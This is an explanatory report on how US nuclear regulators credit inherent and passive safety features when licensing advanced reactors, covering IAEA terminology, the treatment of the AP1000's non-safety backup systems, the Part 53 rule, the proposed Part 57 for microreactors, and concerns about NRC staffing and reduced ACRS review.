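# Regulatory credit for inherent safety features in advanced reactor licensing

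## Inherent and passive safety, and what a licence can credit

To get a licence for a nuclear reactor, a company must show a regulator that the plant meets a long list of safety requirements. Regulators wrote most of these requirements for large water-cooled plants, which need pumps, backup electricity and trained operators to stay safe after something breaks. Some newer designs need these much less because they have small cores, fuels and coolants with helpful physical properties, and cooling that runs on gravity or natural convection. Their developers therefore ask for a smaller zone with evacuation plans around the plant, for example, or permission to leave out the conventional containment building. A regulator gives regulatory credit when it relaxes, replaces or drops a requirement because it accepts that a design feature already achieves the requirement's purpose. The developer argues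 for the credit in a safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Decay heat and the three safety functions

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that keep it going, but the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and continue to release heat as they decay. This heat starts at a few per cent of the reactor's full power and falls over hours and days. In a large core, it is enough to boil off the water and melt the fuel if nothing carries it away, so the reactor still needs cooling after shutdown to stay safe.

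Designers divide safety into three functions: controlling the reaction, removing the heat, and keeping the radioactive material in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists these as Requirement 4 in its plant design standard, *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024). Inherent and passive features can both serve these functions. Inherent safety comes from removing a hazard or from a physical property that always acts, and it needs no equipment. A passive feature is equipment that works by gravity, natural circulation or stored energy, without external power.

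Designers can make control of the reaction inherent by choosing fuel and coolant so that the reaction slows down as the core heats up, a property called a negative temperature coefficient. Control rods that fall into the core under their own weight when a signal releases them are passive. A core of low enough power can lose its decay heat inherently, by conduction and radiation through the material around it, whereas a more powerful one may need a passive system such as a heat exchanger in a pool of water, with natural circulation bringing the heat to it. A coolant that works near atmospheric pressure is an inherent aid to retention because it removes the pressure that would otherwise push radioactive material out through a break. The metal tube or ceramic coating around the fuel is a passive barrier that holds the material in by staying intact.

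### What "inherent" and "passive" mean

The words "inherent" and "passive" have long appeared in sales material. The usual reference for their technical meaning is the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), better known as TECDOC-626, which grew out of a 1988 meeting in Västerås, Sweden. In a later guide to reactor terminology, the IAEA still described it as the most common reference for classifying passive systems. The drafters wanted definitions that would pass a "sanity test": nobody should be able to use them to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before the accidents.

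In TECDOC-626, inherent safety means eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design concept. A plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. Each claim of inherent safety covers one named hazard, and a power reactor has several: the fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity that could drive a surge in power, and the energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and reactive chemicals. A reactor would have to eliminate all of them to be inherently safe as a whole. TECDOC-626 considers this impossible at practical power sizes and advises against using the unqualified phrase "inherently safe" for any plant.

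Licensing practice is looser than this strict standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) named a negative temperature coefficient as an example of "inherent or passive means" in its *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008). Such a coefficient always acts, but it limits a power surge rather than making one impossible. Anyone judging a claim of inherent safety would do well to ask which hazard the feature addresses and whether it removes or only reduces that hazard.

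The term "passive" describes how equipment works. To go from its normal state to its safety state, a system needs a trigger, a source of energy, and a way to keep operating afterwards. The IAEA calls a system passive if it supplies all three itself, and recognises four categories of passive system, from the most self-contained to the least.

| Category | What moves, and what starts it | Examples |
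|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing moves. No signal, no outside power, no moving parts, no flowing fluid | Fuel cladding; cooling by conduction and radiation alone |
| B | Fluid flows, driven only by the conditions of the accident | Natural circulation through a heat exchanger in a water pool |
| C | Mechanical parts move too, pushed by the process itself | Check valves, spring-loaded relief valves, rupture discs |
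| D | An external signal triggers the action, using stored energy such as a battery; the rest is passive | Control rods that drop by gravity after a trip signal; gravity-fed cooling behind a battery-powered valve |

The category letters do not rank systems by quality. A category D system may be a better choice than a category B system for the same job, and active systems with variable controls can do some jobs more precisely than any passive one. A passive system is also not necessarily reliable. An early draft defined passive as "no moving parts", with a footnote of exceptions, and the group disagreed about check valves, which let fluid through in one direction and open under the pressure of the flow itself. Some members did not trust them enough to call them passive. The drafters resolved the disagreement by distinguishing passivity, which depends on the principle of operation, from reliability,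 which depends on design quality, manufacture, maintenance and much else.

A pump in a conventional plant pushes hard enough to force open a sticking valve, but gravity and small differences in density may not. Crutchfield (1995), in *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132*, a memorandum that gathered the NRC's positions on passive water-cooled designs, cited IAEA estimates that check valves fail to open or close 3 to 30 times per million hours, compared with 0.001 to 0.01 times for truly passive components. By these estimates, a check valve fails hundreds or thousands of times as often as a pipe or a tank, and about as often as an active component. The NRC decided that its staff would treat check valves in passive safety systems as active parts, and assume that any one of them might fail, unless the designer could show a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per year or less.

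### The regulator and its vocabulary

The NRC reviews the reactors developers propose; it does not design or promote them. Its technical staff write a safety evaluation, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of outside experts, reviews in a public letter. In *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022), the committee endorsed NuScale's method for sizing the emergency zone around a small water-cooled reactor. It also told the staff to examine the underlying risk model rigorously when an applicant used the method, and said it would review the first such application itself.

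A review starts from the general design criteria, the minimum requirements in an appendix to the NRC's reactor regulations. Criterion 34, for example, requires that a plant be able to remove residual heat after losing either its offsite or its onsite power, even if one component also fails. The criteria fit water-cooled plants best, and the NRC has separate guidance on developing equivalents for other types. If a rule does not suit a design, the applicant can ask for an exemption from that rule, which the NRC grants on a case-by-case justification.

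Such a request can draw on both traditional engineering calculations of how the plant behaves in specified accidents and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the NRC describes as estimating what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In a PRA, analysts start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, then consider whether each system in turn works or fails and assign a probability to each outcome. Analysts use both methods to estimate the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of radioactive material released in an accident, and then calculate the dose to people nearby.

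Reviewers weigh all this against defence in depth, the principle that safety should rest on several independent layers of protection. Most regulatory credits are requests to reduce or remove one of those layers. Even if an applicant shows that the remaining layers are very good, the reviewer will also want to know what happens if the applicant is wrong about them.

### The credits on offer

Applicants can seek credit of roughly six kinds.

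| Credit | Requirement relaxed | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller emergency planning zone | Detailed protective planning out to about 10 miles | Across a wide range of accidents, doses at the proposed boundary stay within the criteria behind the 10-mile zone |
| Functional containment | A pressure-tight building around the reactor | A set of barriers, such as coated fuel and coolant, together retains the radioactive material in the accidents analysed |
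| No safety-grade electric power | Offsite and onsite AC power supplies that meet the full safety standard | Cooling and shutdown work without AC power, and something reliable takes over when the stored water or energy runs out |
| Fewer operators | Minimum numbers of licensed operators on shift | No accident needs quick human action, and a smaller crew can oversee the plant |
| Lighter security | The scale of the guard force and armed response | Sabotage could not cause a large release, or the design itself delays and defeats an attacker |
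| Entry to a simpler rule | The full set of requirements for large plants | The design meets the rule's entry conditions, for instance on the harm its worst accident could do |

An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is the area for which authorities plan protective actions, such as evacuation, in advance. According to the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, NuScale's method for sizing the zone uses a dose criterion of 1 rem (10 millisieverts) for design-basis accidents and for less severe core accidents in which the containment holds. For the most severe core accidents, it uses an acute dose of 200 rem, with the aim of avoiding early deaths and injuries. The 10-mile EPZ distance dates from 1978, when analysts knew little about how severe accidents unfold, and the regulations already allowed case-by-case sizing for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors of 250 megawatts of heat or less.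 The IAEA warned that a small or zero zone advertised by a vendor may not be achievable everywhere because national rules differ.

Hermes, Kairos Power's molten-salt-cooled test reactor, is a current example of functional containment. According to the NRC's *Hermes*, the reactor relies mainly on its TRISO fuel for containment. This fuel consists of uranium kernels less than a millimetre wide, each sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The newest kind of credit is simpler rules, including the NRC's Part 53 and its proposed Part 57.

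Reductions in staffing and security have less support in NRC policy. In its 2008 statement, the NRC encouraged designs that need fewer operator actions and build security into the plant's structure, but it did not relax its rules on staffing or security. Every licensee must still be able to defend against the "design basis threat", the NRC's standard attack scenario.

Nearly every row of the table depends on one of two facts: little radioactive material can get out, or the plant can stay safe for a long time without intervention. A developer who can prove both has the basis for several credits. But if the source term turns out to be wrong, the small emergency zone, the lack of a containment building and the lighter security all lose their justification at once. A reviewer who applies defence in depth therefore has good reason to assess the credits together.

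### Encouraged but not required

The NRC's written policy has favoured simpler designs for four decades. In its first policy statement on advanced reactors, in July 1986, the Commission said it expected them to have more margin before reaching safety limits, or to use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to perform their safety functions (as the NRC later quoted the statement). The Commission revised the statement in 2008, mainly to add security, emergency preparedness and protection against theft.

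The 2008 text lists attributes that could help a design win acceptance, including simpler systems for shutdown and heat removal, longer time constants (so that operators have time to diagnose a problem), fewer required operator actions, and an emphasis on preventing accidents over limiting their consequences. Eight people and organisations commented on the draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, wanted the expectations written into the general design criteria, which would have made them binding. The NRC refused, saying that the criteria are minimum requirements and that the policy was not meant to raise the minimum. A North Carolina campaign group argued that the NRC could hardly call for safer new reactors without admitting that the old ones were unsafe. The NRC replied that advanced reactors need only provide the same degree of protection as existing plants.

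A developer who adopts the attributes exceeds the minimum voluntarily, and the statement is vague, probably on purpose, about what the developer gets in return. The number and nature of the requirements "may depend on" how far a design has the attributes, but listing an attribute "does not necessarily mean" that specific licensing criteria will attach to it. The statement does not assign a specific relaxation to any feature. The developer does take on a definite obligation to test any simplified, inherent or passive means the design relies on. The tests must confirm that the features perform as predicted, yield enough data to validate the computer codes, and show that interactions between systems are acceptable.

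### The backup systems that stayed under oversight

The policy's first serious test came in the 1990s, when vendors brought the NRC passive water-cooled designs, including Westinghouse's AP600. Their safety systems used gravity, density differences and stored energy instead of pumps to move cooling water, with batteries or compressed air to operate valves. The plants still had pumps and diesel generators, which they would normally use first, but the designers classed nearly all of this equipment as non-safety. This exempted it from the strict quality and redundancy rules for safety-related equipment, which is the equipment the accident analysis relies on.

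NRC staff were not ready to disregard the pumps, and Crutchfield recorded two reasons. Operating experience with passive systems was scarce and the driving forces were weak, so some uncertainty would remain after any test programme. The utilities' specification also required the passive systems to work unaided for only 72 hours, after which active equipment might have to refill the water pools or take over the cooling. The staff and the industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed on a compromise called regulatory treatment of non-safety systems. Under it, the backup equipment need not meet every safety-related criterion, but the parts that matter to risk receive some oversight.

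Analysts build a "focused" version of the full PRA that assumes the non-safety backup systems do not work. If the passive systems alone keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and that of a large release below 1 in a million, the backups can mostly stay outside the rules. If not, the analysts add backup systems to the model until the plant meets the goals, and the NRC oversees those systems. Separate criteria cover equipment that the plant needs after 72 hours or to meet certain regulations.

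The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter in its safety evaluation of the AP1000 (the AP600's larger successor), gives the results for a real design. When the analysts assumed that every non-safety system had failed, the large-release frequency exceeded the goal. It fell below the goal once they counted the manual controls of the diverse actuation system, a separate system that can start the safety functions if the main control system fails. Those manual controls therefore received formal operating limits. To compensate for uncertainty in the models, Westinghouse put more equipment under lighter requirements, including the pumped injection system with its onsite power supply and the igniters that burn off hydrogen. For shutdown periods with little water in the reactor, these requirements also covered offsite power, the diesel generators and the cooling-water systems.

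The NRC still gave the AP1000 credit for its passive systems. The design has no safety-related sources of AC power, and the NRC granted a partial exemption from criterion 17, on electric power, for the offsite supply. But the staff based that decision on the controls on the backup equipment. They had taken the same approach to shutdown temperature. NRC guidance called for safety-grade systems that could bring a pressurised-water reactor below 93°C within 36 hours. A passive system that transfers its heat to a pool of water cannot cool the reactor below the water's boiling point. Crutchfield noted that the cold state was meant to allow inspection and repair, and the NRC accepted 215.6°C as a "safe stable condition", provided that the passive systems performed acceptably and the question of the backups was resolved acceptably. In both cases the NRC replaced a prescriptive requirement with a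 performance requirement plus conditions.

The NRC continued to use this treatment beyond the designs that prompted it. It applied the treatment to the ESBWR, a passive boiling-water reactor, in *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems*. It also issued a final revision of the matching section in its standard review plan with *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014).

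### What makes a safety case simpler

A reactor with simple safety hardware can still need a complex safety case. The AP1000 replaced safety pumps with tanks and gravity, but its safety case needed new test programmes, a second version of the PRA and a study of how the passive and active systems might interfere with one another.

The number of accident sequences is one source of complexity. If n systems can each work or fail after an initiating event, the event tree has up to 2ⁿ branches, so three systems give up to 8 and six give up to 64. Analysts prune most of these branches, but they have to justify doing so. An inherent feature that rules out the initiating event removes the need for the entire tree. With a passive system, the tree is still needed, but its probabilities change and the new values need supporting evidence. Inherent features are therefore worth more to a safety case than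 passive ones, where a designer can achieve them.

The number of possible interactions grows more slowly, but interactions are harder to see. Six systems form 15 pairs, and in each pair one system might disturb the other. For the AP1000, Westinghouse drew up a matrix of systems that could disrupt others and systems that could be disrupted, and worked through the combinations. The IAEA defined a simplified safety system as one with as few components and as little reliance on support systems as possible. Its stated reasons were fewer operator errors and less maintenance and testing, but such a system also shortens the interaction matrix.

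The size of the safety margin determines how accurate the calculations must be. A crude calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough if the fuel stays hundreds of degrees below the temperature at which it fails, but a narrow margin requires a precise model and data that confirm its precision. This is a difficulty for passive water-cooled plants because the forces driving their coolant flow are weak, and a small error in the predicted flow can change the conclusion about whether a sequence ends in core damage.

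Human actions are the hardest part of a plant to model, so a design that needs none for three days avoids much of the argument about what operators would do. Some of that argument remains, because someone must still refill the water on the fourth day and someone could still take a harmful action. Westinghouse looked mainly for these harmful actions, called errors of commission, because the AP1000 requires so little of its operators. It found one credible maintenance error that the PRA had left out, involving a valve connected to the spent-fuel pool. The NRC judged the risk insignificant because such an accident would develop slowly.

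## The licensing routes and what each asks for

A developer seeking regulatory credit must first choose which set of rules to apply under. The NRC's rules for commercial reactors are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where each licensing route has its own part. The NRC licensed the existing fleet under Parts 50 and 52, opened Part 53 in April 2026, and has proposed a Part 57 for microreactors and similar designs. Under Parts 50 and 52, an inherent feature usually supports a request to set a rule aside. Under Part 53, the applicant includes the feature in a risk analysis and derives many of its own requirements from that analysis. Under Part 57, a design would need inherent features to qualify.

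### Parts 50 and 52: credit by exemption

Part 50 dates from 1956 and Part 52 from 1989, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Under Part 50, the applicant gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then an operating licence once the design is final. This lets a company start building early, at the risk that the NRC later objects to something already built. Kairos chose this route for Hermes. Part 52 offers a single combined licence to build and operate, and allows the NRC to certify a design once for use at many sites. NuScale took its design through Part 52. Before a Part 52 plant can start up, the licensee must show through inspections, tests and analyses that the plant meets criteria the NRC set in advance, and opponents can request a hearing on whether it does.

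Both parts mainly suit large water-cooled plants, as the law firm Orrick notes in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). A developer whose design lacks a required system must generally request an exemption, as Westinghouse did for the AP1000's offsite power supply. A reactor with another coolant may need many exemptions, and its developer must settle the design without being sure the NRC will grant them. On a July 2026 press call, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh called exemptions "inefficient," "not predictable," and "not clear," according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

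Exemptions make a claim easier to judge because the public record shows which requirement the NRC waived and why. The applicant usually has to name the rule, state its purpose, and explain how the design serves that purpose in another way. For some common requests, the NRC has since written general rules, such as 10 CFR 50.160, which lets an applicant size its emergency planning zone by calculated dose.

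### Part 53: requirements that come from the risk analysis

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to create a licensing route that would work for any reactor technology. The NRC published the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The rule created Part 53, but applicants can still use Parts 50 and 52 instead, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

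Part 53 sets separate safety criteria for design-basis accidents, which the plant's safety-related equipment must be able to handle alone, and for all other licensing basis events. In a design-basis accident, a person at the outer edge of the low-population zone around the site must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) while the radioactive cloud passes. According to a footnote in CustomsMobile's online copy of the rule, 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs and does not imply an acceptable dose to the public.

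According to the rule text in CustomsMobile's *Licensing-basis events*, events other than design-basis accidents range from disturbances that operators expect to very unlikely sequences, and must cover combinations of equipment failure, human error and external hazards. Part 53 sets no numerical limit for these events. Section 53.220 (*Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, in the government's online eCFR) requires the applicant to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. The applicant might propose, for example, a limit on the yearly risk of death to people living nearby. It must also provide defence in depth.

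Many of the detailed requirements then follow from the risk analysis. Section 53.450, in the eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, calls for a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The applicant must use the analysis for six purposes:

- to inform the choice of licensing basis events
- to classify equipment by its importance to safety
- to evaluate defence in depth
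- to find every operating state in which an uncontrolled release could occur
- to assess the internal and external events that could lead to one
- to inform limits on plant operation, such as when equipment must be available

The applicant must also update the analysis at least every five years. A PRA is not strictly compulsory, but any substitute must serve the same purpose. The NRC's summary, *Part 53*, describes the role of PRA and similar evaluations as prominent. It traces the approach to an industry-led project whose guidance, NEI 18-04, provides a method for selecting accidents by their frequency and consequences.

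Part 53 also keeps a check that does not depend on estimated frequencies. The applicant must analyze each design-basis accident through to a safe, stable end state, using conservative assumptions and counting only safety-related equipment and permitted human actions. If an inherent feature, such as conduction of decay heat into the surrounding structure, lets the core reach that state with little equipment, few items need to be safety-related. The NRC's nuclear quality-assurance rules apply in full only to safety-related items.

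However, Section 53.440 requires the developer to demonstrate that the feature works, through analysis, testing, a prototype, operating experience or some mix of these. The demonstration must cover the full range of conditions over the plant's lifetime and the effects of one part of the plant on another. For a heat path through solid material, this could mean showing that the material still conducts heat well after decades of radiation and heating.

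Part 53 has a class of equipment, called "non-safety-related but safety-significant", that falls between safety-related equipment and equipment that does not matter to safety. The NRC devised a similar kind of lighter oversight for the AP600's backup equipment, and Part 53 makes it routine.

The NRC's list of Part 53 features includes, as ordinary options, several credits that once needed special treatment. An applicant can use functional containment and does not have to meet the single-failure criterion, the older requirement that a safety system still work after any one component fails. It can propose a smaller operating crew, and at some plants the operators can work under a general licence instead of individual ones. It can also propose a site within a densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people, based on an assessment of the risks and benefits to society.

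The NRC expects the rule to save money. Nuclear News reported an official's estimate that application costs could fall by half or more, and a 2023 draft analysis that put the net saving from a single applicant at $53.6 million to $68.2 million. Both forecasts were made before anyone had completed a review under the rule. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports the rule, says in *Part 53* that the next test is whether the rule changes licensing in practice and whether developers choose it. An applicant who avoids ten exemptions may spend much of the time saved agreeing on risk objectives with the NRC, and the first applicants will have little precedent for what is acceptable.

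### Proposed Part 57: inherent safety as a condition of entry

Part 53 still treats each licence as a separate project and retains complexity suited to larger plants, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). This is a poor fit for companies that want to make many identical small reactors in a factory. The NRC proposed a separate Part 57 for them on 1 May in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It did not set a power limit, reasoning that better inherent safety may justify running a reactor at higher power.

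To enter this route, an applicant would first have to show that an accident would expose no member of the public to more than 1 rem. The calculation assumes that a person stays at the point of highest dose outside the site boundary for the whole accident, without evacuating or sheltering. It also assumes unfavourable weather, leaking barriers, and the failure of one safety-related component.

The applicant could choose between two kinds of accident for this test. A maximum hypothetical accident assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however improbable. It needs relatively little analysis, but the large assumed release may require a bigger site and put more equipment in the safety-related class. A maximum credible accident leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions, and the applicant must justify each omission with more detailed analysis. The NRC acknowledged that two identical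 reactors could have different site boundaries depending on the method, and considered both results acceptable because each would keep the dose below 1 rem.

A dose test alone would not limit Part 57 to small reactors. Dose falls with distance, so a large water-cooled plant could also pass if its owner bought enough land. Many traditional requirements for such plants protect against accidents worse than those analyzed, for instance with portable equipment that crews can use when the installed systems fail. The NRC wanted to leave these requirements out of Part 57, so it needed another way to protect against a larger release than the applicant had calculated. It proposed a limit of 10 tonnes on the thorium, uranium and plutonium in each reactor. Less fuel tends to produce less decay heat, which reduces the need for pumped cooling, and there is less material to escape.

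To choose the limit, NRC staff compared cores ranging from about 5 to 4,400 megawatts of heat. At the start of an operating cycle, the large water-cooled reactors held 71 to 154 tonnes and one large molten-salt reactor held about 43 tonnes. The NRC put the rest at no more than 9.3 tonnes. The limit falls in the wide gap between the large water-cooled reactors and this last group.

Fuel mass is a rough measure of hazard because decay heat depends mainly on the power at which a reactor has been running, and two cores with 9 tonnes of fuel each can run at very different powers. The NRC asked commenters whether to use a heat-based test instead, such as how fast the core would warm up if no heat could escape. That test would follow the physics more closely, but it would require a calculation. A mass limit is useful as defence in depth because a reviewer can check it without trusting the applicant's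 accident model.

Six design attributes support the two numerical tests:

- The reactor's power must fall by itself as the temperature rises, and the reactor must be able to shut down quickly and stay shut down.
- Highly reliable passive systems must keep it cool if the main cooling fails, for instance in a power cut or an earthquake.
- Temperatures and pressures must stay well below what the barriers around the radioactive material can withstand.
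- Shielding must protect workers and the public, including during transport.
- Routine releases of radioactive gas, liquid and solid waste must stay within existing limits.
- Where possible, the design itself must address security risks, so that the plant relies less on guards and procedures.

The first requires an inherent property and the second requires passive equipment. Developers have to argue for credit for such features under Part 50, but would need them just to be eligible for Part 57. The law firm Pillsbury expects the entry criteria to influence design decisions early, because choices about fuel inventory, passive performance and the site boundary could determine which route a developer can use.

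In return, the applicant would receive most of the available credits together. It would have no emergency planning zone, would not necessarily need a traditional containment, and could make its case without extensive PRA. It could use an industry quality-assurance programme instead of the NRC's. National Law Review notes that operators could work under a general licence if the reactor stays within the dose limit without any action from them. The NRC does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants. The licensee would still need emergency plans coordinated with local responders, and physical and cyber security programmes.

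The company would also have to submit its final design and complete operating programmes with its application, and could not fill in details during construction. After one full review, the NRC could treat the design questions as settled for later copies and review only what was specific to each new site or owner. This would make repeat licensing much cheaper, but a mistake that reviewers missed the first time could be repeated in every copy.

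Jack Devanney's *Part 57*, a critical essay on the proposal, calls the dose criterion an exercise in "probability manipulation" and predicts that hired analysts will meet it partly by adjusting the site boundary. The fuel limit prevents the most extreme version, in which a large plant qualifies by buying land. Applicants below the 10-tonne limit can still adjust the boundary, although moving it outward does keep people farther from the reactor. The maximum credible accident leaves more room for manipulation, because the applicant proposes which assumptions to leave out as unrealistic and the result depends on how hard the reviewer pushes back. The Breakthrough Institute takes the opposite view of the criteria, describing the rule as a screened pathway and pointing out that a design that fails the screen must use another route.

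Part 57 was still a proposal in October 2026, when the NRC wrote in another rule that Part 57 would apply "if finalized". A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version. Until the NRC issues it, a developer can design to the proposed criteria but cannot submit an application under them.

### Changes to the existing routes

The NRC is also rewriting the older parts. On 1 July 2026 it issued a 553-page proposal to amend Parts 50, 52, 53, 100 (which covers siting) and several others. Power Magazine counted 17 measures in the proposal, including ones on emergency preparedness, quality assurance and the use of risk analysis in place of prescriptive rules. Nieh said he hoped to send the Commission a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

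The most important measure for inherent safety may be a new definition of "design basis event", which would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Design basis events determine which equipment must meet the strictest standards. If a design makes an event physically impossible, the developer could leave it out of the design basis and would have less need for an exemption from the rules on equipment to handle it. But any developer, including one building a conventional plant with reliable pumps, could argue that an event is merely too rare to be credible. The change could therefore reduce the advantage of removing a hazard over controlling it well, depending on how rare an event must be for the NRC to exclude it.

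Another measure would make it easier to change a certified design during construction. Under Part 52, the most important design information, called Tier 1, is difficult to change after certification. The NRC says some of the changes it had to approve during construction of two AP1000 units at Vogtle in Georgia may not have been important to safety. The proposal would remove the need for an exemption for certain departures that meet specified criteria.

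In October 2026 the NRC completed a narrower change, a final rule on demonstration reactors. It lets a commercial applicant reuse analyses and test data from a design that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has authorised and tested. The rule adds this option to Parts 50 and 53, and the Part 50 amendment also applies to Part 52 applicants. A running reactor can supply some of the test evidence that the NRC requires for inherent and passive features. The Army's Janus programme, for example, awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors in August 2026 to build microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

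The applicant must explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies each NRC requirement for which it is cited, and must address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. For example, a demonstration reactor at a remote federal site may run at lower power or for a shorter time than a commercial plant near a town. The demonstration may also show that natural circulation works in normal operation without testing it in the accident for which the developer wants credit.

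The rule takes effect 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the NRC issued voluntary guidance on using the pathway on 23 November and described the rule as being published separately. An applicant should confirm the effective date before relying on the rule.

### Choosing a route

The table compares the routes for a developer whose safety case depends on inherent or passive features.

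| Route | Evidence burden | Predictability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 50 and 52 | Proof that the feature works, plus a separate justification for every exemption | Familiar process with many precedents for water-cooled plants; uncertain outcome for each exemption | The NRC refuses an exemption or attaches conditions after the developer has fixed the design |
| Part 53 | Heaviest analysis: a PRA or equivalent, conservative accident analysis, and updates at least every five years | Fewer exemptions, but no fixed number for the risk objectives and little precedent | A dispute over the risk model affects equipment classes, staffing and siting together |
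| Part 57 (proposed) | Lightest risk analysis: an accident dose below 1 rem and proof of six attributes, with the final design at the outset | Clear entry tests, if the final rule keeps them | The design misses an entry test, or the NRC changes the test |
| Demonstration data, used with one of the routes above | A comparison of the demonstration reactor with the commercial plant, and new evidence for the differences | Good if the two plants are nearly identical | The demonstration did not cover the accident conditions behind the claim |

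A water-cooled design that departs from only a few rules may do best under Part 52, where the NRC has already ruled on similar exemption requests. A larger reactor with an unusual coolant would need many exemptions there, so Part 53 looks better even though it requires more analysis. Part 57 offers the most to a very small reactor, especially if the company plans to build many copies, but a developer who relies on it now will also need a plan for applying under Part 53 or Part 50.

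### Who checks the claim

All of these routes require more judgement from the reviewer than prescriptive rules do. Compliance with a rule that requires two diesel generators is easy to check, but to decide whether a risk objective is acceptable or an accident is credible, the NRC needs experienced people with enough time to challenge the applicant's analysis.

Both are under pressure from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Meanwhile, the agency has lost staff faster than normal, and the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees, as reported in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell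 told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. He warned that the NRC would at some point ask the remaining staff to do more than they could. Nieh has also acknowledged that the reforms depend on execution, and that the agency will need the right staff skills and internal discipline to make decisions under the new programmes.

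In comments on the demonstration-data rule, opponents argued that it could in effect bypass independent civilian oversight, since some of the data might be classified. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, Oregon's energy department and New York's state energy research authority. Commenters also pointed out that the Energy and War departments may accept different levels of risk and containment arrangements from those for a commercial plant. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, considered the traditional routes slow and expensive.

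The NRC replied that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review" and that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. It also added a subsection to make clear that the safety standards had not changed. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the rule transfers the NRC's legal authority to another department, but it is less reassuring about how deep the reviews will be. Under the executive order, the NRC should look only at risks from the new commercial use and should not revisit those the other department has already addressed. A reviewer who follows that instruction closely could accept an earlier finding about a passive cooling system without repeating the analysis behind it. The reply also doesn't address Crowell's concern about whether the NRC will have enough experienced staff to do an independent review well.

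The ACRS is losing some of its functions too. Section 4(b) of the order told the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires. By July 2026 the ACRS was limiting its licensing reviews to "truly novel and noteworthy" issues, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. The NRC published a direct final rule on 17 November, described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

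The rule sets a minimum of seven committee members. Nine have served over the past year, and the law allows up to 15. The rule also ends the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee, the committee's reviews of NRC safety research every three years, and its power to recommend a new rule and receive a reply within 90 days. The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular review. The savings are small, about $390,000 a year by the NRC's higher estimate.

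Nieh said the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). They may well be right that little will be lost for the first reactor with a new inherent feature, because such a design is novel by definition. Later copies and modifications are less likely to be reviewed by the committee.

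Emergency planning is a bigger gap in the ACRS's reviews. The notice excludes offsite emergency preparedness and physical security from those reviews as unrelated or only tangential to a plant's safety. The committee had planned to review the first application to use NuScale's method for sizing the emergency zone. Under the new rule, it could still examine the accident analysis and source term behind a small zone, but it might need a specific request from the Commission to review the zone itself.

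Members of the public can also challenge a claim in a hearing, and the NRC has tightened those procedures. A rule published on 3 November 2026 introduces three hearing tracks with strict deadlines, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It applies to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December. The NRC dropped proposals to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue the merits before it had admitted their case, but it eliminated the file of documents that its staff used to provide for each hearing. New commercial designs will usually go on the slowest track, which is scheduled to take 18 months. The fastest track covers applications that rely on an earlier NRC approval of the design and also qualify to skip an individual environmental review. Repeat reactors under Part 57 could meet both conditions, so the first application would be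 the best chance to contest an inherent-safety claim.

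## Choosing the accidents the design must survive

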